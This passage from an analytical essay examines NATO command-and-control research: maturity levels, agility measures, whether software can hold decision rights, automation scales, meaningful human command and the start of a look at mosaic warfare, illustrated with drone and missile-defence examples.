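The five regions lie roughly along the diagonal from the cube's conflicted corner to its edge corner, which suggests that decision rights, interactions and information should increase together. An approach off the diagonal is high on one or two of these and low on another. SAS-065's own description puts coordinated C2 off the diagonal, well along the axes for interaction and information but only a little way along the one for decision rights.

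There can be good reasons to stray further. Davis and Huber mention an approach with a great deal of contact and shared information but very narrow decision rights, because a small tactical action could have strategic effects. National leaders may want to decide for themselves whether to strike a mosque or return fire where there are many civilians. In the valley, all the crews could watch the same video and talk all night while each government kept the decision to attack. Taking the video away from the crews would make the three dimensions match, but it would not improve the arrangement.

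A proposal for the US Air Force also seems to go off the diagonal. In *Shared Understanding, Distributed Judgment*, a paper from the Mitchell Institute, an American centre for the study of air and space power, the Air Force major Galey (2026) argues for sharing information tightly while holding decision authority loosely. Galey takes the idea of tight coupling from the organisational theorist Charles Perrow. The parts of a tightly coupled system depend on one another so closely, with so little slack, that a small fault can spread through the whole. If every pilot needs permission from headquarters, an enemy who cuts one link can stop them all. Galey would therefore give everyone the same picture of the battle and delegate most decisions in advance, within limits set by the commander's intent.

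The Battle of Britain is Galey's first example. The Royal Air Force combined reports from radar stations and ground observers into a common picture of incoming raids. The sector stations, which controlled the fighters in each area, then decided when and where to send them without waiting for London. In the offensive air campaign for the Normandy landings, senior commanders similarly planned centrally, but local air commanders redirected fighter-bombers as the battle moved. Galey would keep authority at the top for a short list of exceptions, such as a high risk of escalation, extremely scarce aircraft or irreversible strategic consequences. Anyone who wanted to keep any other decision at the top would have to justify it.

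Whether Galey's proposal is off the diagonal depends on which version of the decision-rights scale we use. If each squadron counts as an entity in a collective, it shares almost everything but cedes few decisions to the whole, so the proposal is off the diagonal. If the air force counts as one organisation, information and decisions are both spread widely, so the proposal is near the edge corner. The second reading seems more natural, because the squadrons received their decision rights from a commander. The proposal still isn't edge C2, since the commander settles in advance who may decide what. Galey's paper is therefore weaker evidence for off-diagonal approaches than its slogan suggests. Galey also cites only historical successes, without comparing them with campaigns in which the same design failed.

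Alberts and colleagues doubted that anyone would choose an off-diagonal approach. They defined it as one in which the interactions or the information don't support the decisions people have to make, or support them inefficiently. This definition makes off-diagonal approaches poor regardless of the evidence. If the term means only distance from the diagonal, whether they perform worse is an empirical question. In one set of simulations, runs near the diagonal were on average more than twice as effective as the others, though the researchers had drawn that diagonal through the best-performing positions.

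Hurricane Katrina is a more realistic warning. NATO's analysts scored interactions and information during the response phase as coordinated, but decision rights as only de-conflicted. The response's effectiveness also scored at the de-conflicted level, which the analysts blamed on the failure to find a way of allocating decision rights. The agencies knew enough to act together before anyone had the authority to make them do so. This evidence is only suggestive, because the same analysts scored both the approach and the results, and they knew what the model predicted.

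Unlike the agencies after Katrina, each government in the drone example has the authority to decide, but it can use that authority only if it also has the information and contact it needs. This is close to what Alberts and colleagues meant by balance, which doesn't require equal scores on the three axes. A minister who can see the video and answer within two minutes may be a good person to hold the right to strike. If she takes forty minutes and the launcher is in the open for ten, she will prevent most of the justified strikes as well as the rash ones.

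## C2 maturity and C2 agility

A C2 approach is a way of operating, and C2 maturity is the range of approaches an organisation or collective can use, with the ability to recognise the right one and change to it. Suppose an officer visits the drone valley on a quiet day and finds the Danes, Poles and Spaniards flying in separate altitude bands and hardly speaking. Their C2 approach is de-conflicted, but she can't tell from this how mature they are. They may know no other way of working together, or they may be able to use edge C2 and have decided that it isn't worth the trouble while the launchers stay in their barns.

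The two ideas are easy to confuse because both have been called "maturity". In 2001 Alberts, Hayes and two colleagues published a "network-centric maturity model" in which an approach was more mature the closer it was to the edge. SAS-065 gave "maturity" its wider meaning, so NATO's maturity model uses "more network-centric" for approaches near the edge instead. In this newer sense, the three forces don't become less mature on the night they go back to altitude bands.

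### Five levels and their toolkits

SAS-065 compared each level of maturity to a toolkit with C2 approaches as the tools. For each level, the table lists the approaches available, what a collective needs before it can add the new one, and which stage of NATO's networking programme the level supports.

| Level | Toolkit | Needed for the new approach | Operational capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Conflicted | Nothing | Stand-alone operations |
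| 2 | De-conflicted | Spotting possible conflicts and setting boundaries; brief contact between a few people | De-conflicted operations |
| 3 | De-conflicted, coordinated | Some common intent and links between plans; an established coordination process | Coordinated operations |
| 4 | De-conflicted, coordinated, collaborative | Common intent, trust and a single plan; compatible systems and a shared working environment for everyone concerned | Integrated operations |
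| 5 | De-conflicted, coordinated, collaborative, edge | Shared intent and understanding; doctrine that gives power to the edge; a robust, secure network reaching every entity | Transformed operations |

SAS-065 regarded conflicted C2 as the absence of collective C2, so it excluded it from the approaches available above level 1. A collective at level 2 therefore has only one approach. At level 3 it can choose between two, and SAS-065 expected it to recognise two kinds of situation and match an approach to each. At level 4 it has to recognise three kinds of situation.

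The third column covers only what a collective needs to run the new approach. A coalition could build the network, rewrite its doctrine and then use edge C2 for everything, including tasks that need only a couple of phone calls. It would meet every requirement in the column, but it wouldn't be at level 5, because it can't tell when to use a different approach.

SAS-065's early draft named the maturity levels after the approaches and called the top one "Agile C2", which combined self-synchronisation with the ability to recognise and adopt the appropriate approach. Collectives at lower levels could also use any approach below their own, but the draft mentioned the ability to choose well only at the top level. In the final model, SAS-065 split "Agile C2" in two. Edge C2 became one of five approaches, and choosing and changing approaches became part of maturity from level 3 upwards. The final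 version is better because a relief coalition with only two ways of working still has to know which one it needs.

A collective's maturity level is limited by its least mature member. If Danish forces can use all four approaches and Polish forces only the first two, de-conflicted and coordinated C2, together they can use only those two. NATO's researchers expected a collective to mature mainly through time spent together, and less through policy or training. This is difficult for planners because, while a brigade can train for years, a disaster-relief coalition may not exist until the day after an earthquake.

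### Choosing an approach and changing in time

Maturity therefore requires having several C2 approaches available, recognising which one fits, and changing to it in time. Recognising the right one requires knowing both which approach suits which situation and which situation one is in. SAS-065's main guide to choosing an approach was how cleanly the partners can divide the problem. The researchers also listed factors such as how many different actors are involved, how stable and familiar the situation is, and whether everyone has the same purpose.

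NATO's *C2 Agility*, the final report of SAS-085, adds that a force has to monitor itself as well as its surroundings. Suppose a cyber-attack takes down the Spanish network. The militia has done nothing new in the valley, but the crews can no longer share video, so the approach that worked yesterday may now fail. Commanders who have known only one approach probably won't have asked anyone to watch for this.

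SAS-065 wrote the least about the third ability, changing between approaches. Its report has four sentences under that heading, which explain why a collective may need to change but not how. SAS-085 went further and drew a timeline of a force trying to keep up with events. On this timeline, the appropriate approach is the most efficient one that meets all the mission's requirements.

In the valley, such a timeline might begin when the militia starts moving its launchers every night. The three forces now need a shared plan, but they take four days to agree on one and miss most of the launchers in the meantime. A month later the launchers stop moving. The forces keep their shared plan for another week, which ties up staff but does no other harm. In NATO's timeline, too, a force that moves late towards the edge does not succeed, whereas moving late in the other direction only makes it somewhat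 less efficient.

If that is generally true, a force has a reason to start closer to the edge than it needs to. SAS-065 called this a "cushion". A force that is already using edge C2 when things get worse doesn't have to learn a new way of working during a crisis. NATO's researchers offered this as a hypothesis that still needed testing. It also fits poorly with the idea of a toolkit, because the better the cushion works, the less reason a force has to use the other C2 approaches in its toolkit.

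### The endeavour space and the agility measure

To compare a force that changes its approach with one that doesn't, we need to know the range of missions and circumstances each might face. SAS-085 called this range an organisation's endeavour space. It includes changes in the world, such as a new enemy tactic or a disease outbreak, and changes in the organisation itself, such as the loss of an ally or a stricter definition of success.

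C2 agility is the ability to use an appropriate approach across that space. SAS-085's simple measure of agility is the share of the space in which the organisation succeeds. NATO's *C2 Agility Theory*, a tutorial on the research, gives an example from a simulated mission to stabilise a failing state. De-conflicted C2 succeeded in 27 of the 54 circumstances, so its agility score was 0.50.

This is the agility of a single approach. For a force with several approaches, SAS-085 counted a circumstance as a success if any of them worked there. That assumes the force always picks the right approach and changes to it without delay. The group admitted that this may not be realistic, and called the ability to pick and change approaches in this way "manoeuvre agility".

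SAS-085 also described a second measure that gives no credit for succeeding under normal conditions:

benchmarked agility = (S − B) / (E − B)

Here S is the part of the space where the force succeeds, B is the part of S that counts as normal conditions, and E is the part where the force would succeed if it always performed as well as it does in normal conditions. Suppose there are 100 circumstances, ten of them normal, and normal performance would be good enough in all 100. A force that succeeds in 70, including the normal ten, scores 0.70 on the simple measure and 60/90, or 0.67, on this one. A force that succeeds only in the normal ten scores 0.10 on the simple measure and zero on this one, which seems closer to what most people mean by agility.

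Both scores depend on where the analyst draws the boundaries of the space. Planners who include only the scenarios they already train for will overestimate the force's agility, while those who include every conceivable disaster will underestimate it and may waste money preparing for the implausible. NATO's researchers considered weighting circumstances by probability but thought it dangerous, because people tend to underrate the unexpected. Without weights, however, a force could score 0.90 and still fail most of the time if its government keeps sending it on missions in the remaining tenth of the space.

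The space didn't even have agreed dimensions. Each study had used its own variables, such as network damage or time pressure, so a score of 0.50 in one could not be compared with 0.50 in another. In 2018 SAS-143 conceded in NATO's slides that the endeavour space was "just a fluffy cloud", and proposed three dimensions for it:

- Dynamics is how fast the situation changes.
- Interdependence is how tightly the parts of the endeavour are coupled, so that what happens in one affects the others.
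- Tractability is high when interactions are linear, so that people can predict roughly what an action will lead to, and low when they are complex.

Splitting each dimension in two gives eight regions. Three forces watching separate valleys for launchers that never move would be in the tractable, loosely coupled, static region, where de-conflicted C2 should be enough. Three forces chasing mobile launchers and decoys through one valley would be in the opposite region, where SAS-065 recommended edge C2. It is harder to choose an approach for the other six. For example, if the situation changes fast and is hard to predict, but events in one valley don't affect the next, it is unclear whether the forces should share everything or leave one another alone. SAS-143 listed the regions without assigning an approach to any of them.

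### An example with 100 cells

Suppose planners divide everything the three forces might face into 100 cells, each a combination of a mission and its circumstances. Edge C2 succeeds in 70 of them and de-conflicted C2 in 30. Both work in 20 of these, so the cells divide up as follows:

| What works | Cells |
|---|---|
| Only edge C2 | 50 |
| Only de-conflicted C2 | 10 |
| Both | 20 |
| Neither | 20 |

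The ten cells where only de-conflicted C2 works might represent nights when the enemy jams the radios. Edge C2 fails because the crews can't see one another's video, but the altitude bands everybody learned on Monday still keep the drones apart.

A force that has both approaches and always picks the right one succeeds in 80 cells, ten more than with edge C2 alone. If it then learns coordinated C2, it gains only three more, because the other two approaches already cover 47 of the 50 cells where coordinated C2 works. A force that had only de-conflicted C2 might gain far more from learning it. The value of a new approach depends on which ones the force already has, so the number of approaches is a poor measure of agility.

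If the force picks the right tool only 80 per cent of the time, it still succeeds in the 20 cells where both tools work, but in only 48 of the 60 cells where just one works. Its total is 68, two fewer than if it had never learned de-conflicted C2.

This happens because a force that always uses edge C2 is already right in 50 of those 60 cells, or 83 per cent. A force that chooses less accurately than that would score higher by always using edge C2. Having more C2 approaches available can therefore lower a force's score unless it always chooses correctly.

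The kind of mistake matters too. Suppose the force uses edge C2 unless it sees clear signs of jamming. It switches correctly in six of the ten cells where only de-conflicted C2 works, and by mistake in two of the 50 where only edge C2 works. It then succeeds in 20 + 48 + 6 = 74 cells, compared with 70 for edge C2 alone, even though it misses four of the cells that need de-conflicted C2. Training officers to recognise a few clear reasons for leaving the usual approach may therefore be worth more than teaching them another approach.

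The numbers are invented, and with others the second tool could be much more useful. If edge C2 worked in only 40 cells, and de-conflicted C2 also worked in ten of those, each tool would be the only one that worked in a substantial part of the space, and having both would help even if the choice between them were mediocre. The example still shows that a toolkit's agility depends on all three abilities. It also shows that SAS-085's calculation gives something close to an upper limit, because it assumes perfect choice and instant change.

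### Does the ladder favour the edge?

SAS-065 insisted that no approach is best for every situation. Yet its five maturity levels are ranked, and each level above level 2 adds an approach closer to the edge. The researchers removed the preference for networks from the meaning of "maturity", but one could reasonably suspect that the numbering reintroduced it.

In the example, a force that can use only edge and de-conflicted C2 succeeds in up to 80 cells. Because it lacks coordinated C2, it can't reach level 3 and ranks at level 2, the same as a force that can only de-conflict and succeeds in 30. SAS-065 avoided this case by assuming that anyone who can use a more networked approach can always go back to a less networked one. NATO's SAS-085 group pointed out this assumption and acknowledged that a real organisation may be unable to use every approach at its level, or may not need to. Going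 back also takes skill, and crews who have spent a year following whoever has the best view may not be good at staying below 1,000 metres when they can see something interesting at 1,200.

Level 5, the highest maturity level, raises another doubt. If an edge collective can look as if it were using another approach, a level 5 collective has only one approach, edge, which can imitate the other three. Imitation may be enough among the Danes, Poles and Spaniards, but not with a local army that they don't trust with their video, because that army needs a fixed boundary it can rely on.

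SAS-065 also contradicted itself about whether every organisation should aim for the highest level of maturity. In one chapter of NATO's report, "the highest C2 Maturity Level 5 is always sought", because it contains every approach. In another, "more maturity or agility is not always desirable", because of its cost. That chapter introduces "requisite maturity", the level an organisation's likely missions call for. If de-confliction would be enough for all of those missions, reaching level 3 might not be worth the effort. The second position is better, since the first would make sense only if greater maturity cost nothing.

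NATO's researchers can answer the objection largely by pointing to requisite maturity. They can also say that the ladder ranks what an organisation is able to do, so a level 5 force that chooses altitude bands is using its maturity well. SAS-085 wrote that maturity should mean the ability to move among approaches. NATO's researchers argued against always adopting the most networked approach available, because it fails in some missions and circumstances. For example, it may need more messages than the network can carry. They also mentioned trade-offs among speed, correctness, shared awareness, costs and risks.

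This answers the criticism that the model recommends that commanders use edge C2 every day. It is less convincing about what the model implies governments should buy, because an organisation can reach a higher maturity level only by acquiring more networked approaches. An organisation that became much better at choosing between the two approaches it already had would stay at level 3.

SAS-085's evidence doesn't settle whether that preference is justified. In its simulations, which assumed perfect switching, having the whole toolkit instead of just its most networked approach added on average only 0.3 per cent of the endeavour space. These results strongly support edge C2 but give little support for the rest of the toolkit, which is roughly the reverse of what the authors' reply would have to show. NATO's tutorial accordingly advises an organisation that can adopt only one approach to choose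 the most networked one it can. But the simulated spaces consisted largely of easier and harder versions of the same challenge, so an approach that could handle the hardest version would usually handle the others too.

SAS-065's earlier case studies support the same conclusion but have a similar weakness. According to NATO's account, whenever a collective failed because it lacked an appropriate C2 approach, it needed a more networked one. Few coalitions of the 1990s and 2000s were networked enough to fail from too much networking, so these cases were unlikely to show that it does harm.

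An assessor could avoid the problem by replacing the level number with a record of which approaches the collective has used, how often it chose a suitable one in exercises, and how long each change of approach took. The force with only edge and de-conflicted C2 would then get credit for both, and a force that had improved its judgement without buying anything could show that improvement.

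## Whether a machine can hold decision rights

If a staff officer chose who should repair a bridge, NATO's researchers would count her as holding decision rights. David Alberts thinks they should also count a program that did the same work.

### From autonomy to decision rights

Alberts and Conley start from the definition of a C2 approach, which allocates decisions among the participants in an operation. An autonomous system makes some of those decisions. When a program picks which engineer company to send to a bridge, nobody else makes that choice, and the company's captain acts on it. Whoever gave the program that job has therefore delegated a decision right to it. Commanders allocate decision rights by choosing a C2 approach, so they should decide how much autonomy to give their machines as part of the same choice.

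The first premise is true by definition, and anyone can check the second by watching what the machine does. The step from settling a question to holding a right is less obvious. Alberts and Conley make that step by defining both automation and autonomy as kinds of delegation. In automation, an agent receives selected decision rights and uses them within specified rules of engagement. In autonomy, it receives them within the commander's intent. This second definition covers people, robots and software. A program is automated if it follows the rule "if a bridge fails, send the nearest engineers", and autonomous if it is instructed only to keep the road open and works out for itself that this requires engineers.

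Whether the step holds depends on which definition of a decision right we use. If a right belongs to whoever exercises it, as in SAS-065's main definition, the program has one as soon as it picks a company. If a right belongs to whoever others accept as authoritative, the program also needs the captain's cooperation. It has the right if she reads its message and starts her engines, but not yet if she phones headquarters every time to ask whether a human agrees. A machine can hold a decision right under either definition, but under the second, installing it isn't enough to give it one.

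Alberts and Conley wrote that autonomy "is, in fact, an approach to command and control". That goes too far, because the freedom of one program is only a small part of a C2 approach. In *Agility, Automation, and Autonomy*, a paper written two years later for the Institute for Defense Analyses (a research centre that works for the US government), Alberts (2017) called the choice of autonomy level an integral part of choosing a C2 approach. This weaker claim is enough to support the practical point that commanders shouldn't leave the choice of autonomy level to the people who buy the software.

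### Software agents as decision nodes

The same paper describes a model in which people and programs appear side by side. Alberts treats each dimension of the C2 approach space as a network:

- For decision rights, the nodes are decision-makers. Each has certain rights and some relationship of authority with every other node.
- For information, the nodes are sensors and processing centres.
- The interactions are the links among the decision-makers, and between them and their sources of information.

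A communications network carries the traffic. Alberts calls the whole a composite network because its parts differ in kind and depend on one another. People are decision nodes because they can act independently, and Alberts argues that it makes sense to treat anything else with some degree of autonomy as a decision node too.

In the drone valley, the decision nodes would include the Danish, Polish and Spanish crews, a program that decides which crew's video gets priority when the network is crowded, and a second program that cuts off any computer it flags as possibly infected with a virus. Suppose the second program isolates the Spanish base at midnight. The Spaniards can no longer see the others' video, and by ten past twelve the three forces are keeping to their old altitude bands. No officer chose this change from edge to de-conflicted C2, and the officers may not even know about it. According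 to Alberts, case studies and anecdotes suggest that commanders and staffs usually believe their chosen approach is working as intended when a different one is in use.

The model has a measure for this gap, the quality of the decision-makers' network, which is the distance between the approach people's behaviour reveals and the one that suits the mission. That measure has the problems described earlier with distances in the cube, but the model at least gives an analyst a reason to check the software as well as the staff for the cause of a shift.

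Alberts notes that the general practice is to keep robots and other machines with a physical presence on the battlefield under some form of direct human control. Software inside the networks gets much less scrutiny. People have thought it has little autonomy because programmers wrote it in advance to follow specific rules, so it rarely comes up when anyone plans a C2 approach. They have also thought it has no override (a human's power to veto, stop or reverse a machine's decision) that works during an operation. This combination is odd, because a commander can revoke a lieutenant's narrow decision right over the radio in seconds, while a routing program may keep an equally narrow one until somebody rewrites the code.

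The same omission appears in accounts of the US Navy's Cooperative Engagement Capability, a prominent early example of network-centric warfare. The system links the radars and missile launchers of several ships, so that one ship can fire at a target only another can see. Alberts quotes a 1995 description in which a designated unit could activate a "coordination doctrine". Software would then recommend engagements to each ship, based on calculations for the whole force. Advocates of networks cited the system as proof that shared awareness gave a force more combat power, but it was equally an example of software advising captains on who should shoot.

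Unnoticed software is a problem for this argument, though. If the crews in the valley don't know that a program ranks their video, they can hardly accept its authority to do so. Under the definition based on acceptance, the program then controls an outcome without having a right to, like the scout who reported only one of three tracks. "Delegation" is also an odd word here, because the commander never decided to give the program anything. A designer did so years earlier, possibly without thinking of it as a matter of command. Alberts addresses the paper to system designers and buyers as well as commanders, which suggests some awareness of this. An analyst who wants a complete list of who decides what should include such programs, whatever we call their power, and note that nobody knowingly granted it.

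### What automation scales leave out

Engineers were grading the division of work between people and machines long before NATO's groups took up the subject. One well-known scale, which Alberts reproduces, has ten levels and comes from a 2000 paper by Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens.

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the human decides and acts |
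| 2 | Lists the options |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the human approves |
| 6 | Carries it out unless the human vetoes it within a set time |
| 7 | Acts, then always tells the human |
| 8 | Acts, and tells the human only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and tells the human only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides and acts on everything, ignoring the human |

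The scale helps make vague claims precise. "The commander can refuse the program's plan" might mean that the engineers wait until she approves it, which is level 5, or that they leave in ten minutes unless she objects, which is level 6. If she is asleep, the engineers would leave only at level 6.

A machine's level on the scale is a poor measure of its authority. One program at level 6 might reroute fuel trucks and allow ten minutes for a veto, while another launches missiles and allows six seconds. The scale also doesn't record what information the machine and the human each have or whether they can communicate, and Alberts objects that its levels can't be placed in the C2 approach space without these details. Scales of this type are also designed for one machine working with an unspecified number of people. Alberts expects future forces to contain teams of people, mixed teams, and teams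 made up only of machines, and the scale doesn't specify which of two programs gives way when their decisions conflict.

Some of this criticism applies more to the list than to the paper it comes from. Parasuraman and his colleagues proposed choosing a separate level for gathering information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. NASA engineers did something similar in 2003 for a crewed spacecraft. They made a separate eight-level scale for each of the four functions in the "OODA loop" of the American military theorist John Boyd, in which a fighter observes, orients, decides and acts. Scales of this kind can represent a mechanical version of our scout. A program that gathers and filters every report before the commander sees it would score high on observing and low on deciding, even if its filtering leaves her only one route to choose.

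Alberts proposes a scale with more attributes. It grades a machine by the kind of override people have, how closely they must monitor it, and how much information and communication it needs.

| Degree of autonomy | Override | Monitoring | Machine's information and networking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | None | Not applicable | Extensive access |
| Conditional | Conditional | Focused | Extensive access |
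| Functional | Hands off, by exception only | Limited, continuous | Appropriate access |
| Limited functional, upper grade | Hands off | Continuous | Limited access |
| Limited functional, lower grade | Hands on | Continuous | Limited access |
| None | Not applicable | Not applicable | Some sensors and communications of its own |

The first two columns belong together because someone who isn't watching can make little use of an override. To veto a bad route, the commander has to know that the program has chosen one, know enough about the roads to see what is wrong with it, and have a working link to the trucks. Alberts draws here on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, whose 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation* attacked the idea that automating a process lets people disengage from it. They still have to handle the situations the machine can't, and they need training and practice to take over.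 A dispatcher who hasn't planned a convoy by hand for a year may do it poorly when the program fails.

In the table, people monitor less as autonomy rises, and not at all at full autonomy, but in the surrounding text Alberts expects greater autonomy to give the human more variables to watch and a more complicated job. Both could be true if the human checks the machine less often but has more to understand each time. In that case, a force can't assume that raising a machine's autonomy will save any staff time.

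The table leaves out the kind of decision, although Alberts considers it of paramount interest. The paper calls for a separate classification that would begin by separating simple decisions, where the machine picks from alternatives somebody has already defined, from complex ones, where it has to come up with the alternatives itself. It would also record how uncertain the conditions are and whether the machine has to analyse new information as it arrives. A program can make a huge number of simple decisions. These distinctions help to show how capable a program has to be, but not how much harm it could do. Whether to fire is a simple decision by this standard and planning a week of fuel deliveries from scratch is a complex one, yet most commanders would let a machine plan the deliveries before they let it decide whether to fire.

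### SAS-143's collaborator and its hypotheses

According to NATO's slides, SAS-143's non-human intelligent collaborator must decide and act alongside people, and the machine and its human partners must complement one another's decision-making. To complement them, the machine must understand complex ideas relevant to the work, adapt to its surroundings, and combine skill at the task with social and team skills.

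The road program probably fails this test. It can find the nearest engineers, but it doesn't detect that their captain has been awake for thirty hours and won't admit it. But a machine can hold decision rights without being a collaborator. The group's definition of a socio-technical organisation includes organisations that grant significant rights to "autonomous systems". Alberts had already warned that the near-term problem would be machines that fall short as teammates. The paper cites ten requirements from the psychologist Gary Klein and his co-authors, including that people and machines can predict one another and that people can redirect the machine. Forces were routinely giving decision rights to machines that met few of these requirements.

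The slides contain four statements about how machine decision rights would affect C2:

- The position of a C2 approach in the space doesn't depend on how far decision rights go to non-human entities.
- Approaches that delegate rights to such entities will be more agile, which the group meant to test for each approach.
- These approaches will be more efficient while an operation goes to plan, and less efficient when the situation changes.
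- The last is really a question, about whether the human partners will accept the delegation.

The first reading matters most for deciding whether the cube can measure machine authority. Suppose the traffic office on the mountain road replaces its three dispatchers with three programs. Each program schedules the same convoys as its predecessor, exchanges messages with the same people and has the same information. The counts of who decides, who deals with whom and who knows what stay the same, so the office keeps its position in the cube. On this reading, the hypothesis follows from how the researchers built the cube. It also means that measuring position cannot distinguish an office run by people from an otherwise identical one run by programs.

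It is much less plausible as a prediction about real organisations, because few offices would make such a tidy exchange. One program would probably replace all three dispatchers, which would concentrate the decision rights. The drivers might also stop ringing for news of the ice, as they did when there were dispatchers. The machine would then have moved the office along two dimensions, even though the cube has no axis for machines.

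The second and third statements can both be true, because SAS-085's measure of agility counts only successes, and a force can succeed inefficiently. If the militia changes its habits and the software keeps sending drones to empty barns, the crews may waste half the night correcting it and still find the launchers before dawn.

Elsewhere in the slides, the group proposed that defending networks under heavy attack requires delegating decision rights to machines, and that the approach suited to a given cyberspace operation depends on how many rights the machines have. This is also compatible with the first hypothesis, because replacing people with programs might change how well an approach works without changing its position in the space. A headquarters that has to approve every blocked connection may be too slow to stop an attack that spreads in seconds, but adequate if a program does the approving.

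NATO's slides label all of these hypotheses "partial and preliminary". By November 2018 the group had made initial runs in ELICIT, an experimental game in which players pool pieces of information to work out the details of a planned attack. The group said it was then ready to begin work on its own hypotheses. *Agile Multi-Domain Command and Control* (Alberts, 2020), an account of the group's work in progress, treats organisations that include non-human collaborators as within the scope of the C2 approach space. NATO C2COE's announcement of the final report contains no results on machine decision rights. The 2018 statements are therefore best read as hypotheses.

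In the same 2020 paper, Alberts wrote that delegating a decision right doesn't ensure that anyone will exercise it, because people may hesitate for reasons that include their home organisation's culture, their training and how well their team has bonded. A nervous liaison officer, for example, may ring her own headquarters about a decision she is entitled to make. Software doesn't hesitate for these reasons, so a commander who delegates generously to cautious officers and then gives the same rights to a program may in practice delegate far more than she is used to.

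### Rights and responsibility

By 2023 the subject had its own session at the main C2 research symposium. The programme, International C2 Institute's *28th ICCRTS Track 4*, lists a paper by Bakken, Lund-Kordahl and Bjurström subtitled "Who's in Command When AI Takes Control?" Many officers would answer that a person is, and that talk of machines with rights confuses the matter. A right to decide is a form of authority, and in a chain of command authority comes with a duty to answer for its use. A court martial can't try a program as it could try a captain who sends her engineers onto a collapsing bridge. According to this objection, the program has no decision rights because it executes a decision that the commander made when she switched it on.

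Military doctrine gives the objection some support. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, quote the Australian Defence Force's list of what makes up command. A commander has responsibility, authority and accountability, makes decisions, and leads. The Australian researchers want people to keep accountability throughout any operation that uses AI. They also reject the idea of an "accountability gap" around autonomous weapons, on the grounds that a chain of human decisions always leads up to their use.

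But they don't conclude that machines merely execute. They object to "meaningful human control", the widely discussed demand that a person directly oversee a weapon and be able to intervene. They argue that such oversight defeats the purpose of autonomy and is often impossible when an enemy jams the radios. They would replace it with "meaningful human command", in which a commander sets the purpose and limits of a mission and the machine works out how to achieve it.

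They illustrate this with a fictional story about a driverless vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander picks one of three routes the vehicle has offered, tells it to put concealment before speed, and asks for a message with a recommendation if any deviation would add more than 5 per cent to the journey. The vehicle slows down to raise less dust, which adds 2 or 3 per cent and needs no permission. Then a fallen tree blocks the route, and the only acceptable detour adds 7 per cent. The vehicle's message to the commander fails to get through, but it takes the detour anyway. The commander receives the message when the vehicle is already partway round, and approves.

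The vehicle decided whether to take the detour, and the commander answers for that decision. Hepworth and colleagues give the vehicle "decision authority" over how to carry out the mission but leave the commander accountable for the result. Their paper therefore supports the objection's premise that only people can be responsible, but counts against its conclusion. The story shows that people who insist on human accountability can still need a way to say that the machine decided, though because it is invented, it can't show that such a vehicle would choose well.

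Defenders of the C2 approach space can reply to the objection in the same way. The model describes who settles a question, which is separate from who answers for the result. Neither the definition by exercise nor the definition by acceptance refers to blame. Human organisations also separate the two. For example, a minister may resign over a decision that an official made without her knowledge.

The reply is right, but it means the model can miss a difference that most people would consider important. When a commander delegates to a captain, both can be held to account, and the captain knows it. She can refuse an unlawful order, and an inquiry can ask her what she was thinking. If the commander delegates to a program instead, only the commander can be held to account, yet the two arrangements may look identical on the decision-rights dimension. Hepworth and colleagues would fill the gap with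 controls and norms across the whole unit. That may work for training and testing, but it could also spread responsibility for a wrong turning so widely that nobody is responsible enough. A safer remedy is to add a column to the table of decisions suggested earlier, so that each row names a person who answers for the decision as well as whoever makes it.

### A missile-defence system under preset rules

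A system with almost no discretion is a harder test for both positions. A warship's defences, for example, might have an automatic mode that fires at any object that is heading for the ship at more than 600 metres per second and doesn't send a friendly identification signal. The captain switches the mode on at 2:00 a.m. At 3:12 the radar detects an incoming object, and nine seconds later the ship fires, which the captain learns only from hearing it.

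| Question | Who settled it | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|
| What kinds of object may the ship fire at automatically? | The officials who approved the rules | Those officials |
| Should the automatic mode be on tonight? | The captain | The captain |
| Does this object fit the rules? | The software | The captain, and those who tested and approved the software |
| Which launcher fires, and when? | The software | The same people |

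The objection fits the first two rows well. People decided what to fire at and when to allow firing, so it would be misleading to credit the software with a policy on missiles. The system is automation under Alberts and Conley's definitions because it works within set rules, and it is not a collaborator in SAS-143's sense.

The third row is a problem for the claim that the system merely executes the captain's decision. Suppose a friendly fighter with a broken identification transmitter is flying at 580 metres per second. The radar overestimates its speed by 30, so the software classes it as a missile and the ship shoots it down. Taken literally, the captain's decision was to spare anything slower than 600, so the ship acted on the software's answer instead of hers. It had also acted on the software's answer on every earlier night, but nobody had reason to notice because the two answers happened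 to agree.

If an operator had been at the console with the same rulebook and the same faulty reading, we would say that he judged the fighter to be a missile, and we would list him as the person who settled the question. It seems arbitrary to leave the row blank because software did the job instead. This malfunction differs from a rifle misfiring, which nobody calls a decision by the rifle, because a soldier with a rifle has normally picked the target herself. Nobody on the ship picked the fighter as a target, since it wasn't there when the captain made her last decision at two o'clock.

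The reply also implies, awkwardly, that a landmine settles whether a footstep is heavy enough and that a thermostat has taken over a decision right from whoever used to light the boiler. Alberts grades autonomy by degrees and sets no minimum for a device to count. Perhaps none is needed, because an analyst can ask whether a person would otherwise have had to settle the question and whether the answer matters to the operation. The thermostat passes the first test but usually fails the second. The landmine passes both, and it is not absurd to say that an army that lays mines has handed over a decision its sentries used to make.

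After the loss of the fighter, investigators would ask why the captain used the automatic mode with friendly aircraft nearby, and why the testers missed the radar's error. They would not hold the software responsible. But they would find the error only if someone had recorded that, during the nine critical seconds, the software decided what the object was.

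## Describing human command and machine control with the three dimensions

The ship's software answered one question about one object, under rules that officials had approved long before. In *Mosaic Warfare*, Clark, Patt and Schramm (2020) proposed giving software the far larger job of working out which forces should carry out an operation, with what tactics and by what routes. They called this "human command and machine control". They wrote the study for the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), a research institute in Washington, and DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, sponsored it. Mosaic warfare was DARPA's own concept, and Patt had been a deputy director of one of its offices.

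The concept begins with a change in the makeup of forces. A navy might replace a group of three destroyers with one frigate and several uncrewed boats, each with only one or two functions. Commanders could combine these units in many ways and recombine them during an operation, making their purpose hard for an enemy to guess. A human staff would struggle to manage so many units, so software would combine them.

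### From task to orders

Suppose one commander now runs sixty small drones in the valley where the militia hides its launchers. Under the CSBA arrangement, she and the software would share the work like this:

1. She works out an approach that fits her superiors' intent. She then enters the tasks, with their priority, timing, place and acceptable risk, and an estimate of the enemy's strength.
2. The software finds the drones it can reach by radio and keeps their number manageable. She picks the ones it may use.
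3. The software asks each drone what it could contribute, and the drones "bid" for tasks. A drone makes a better bid if it is close, fast, in good condition and carries the right equipment.
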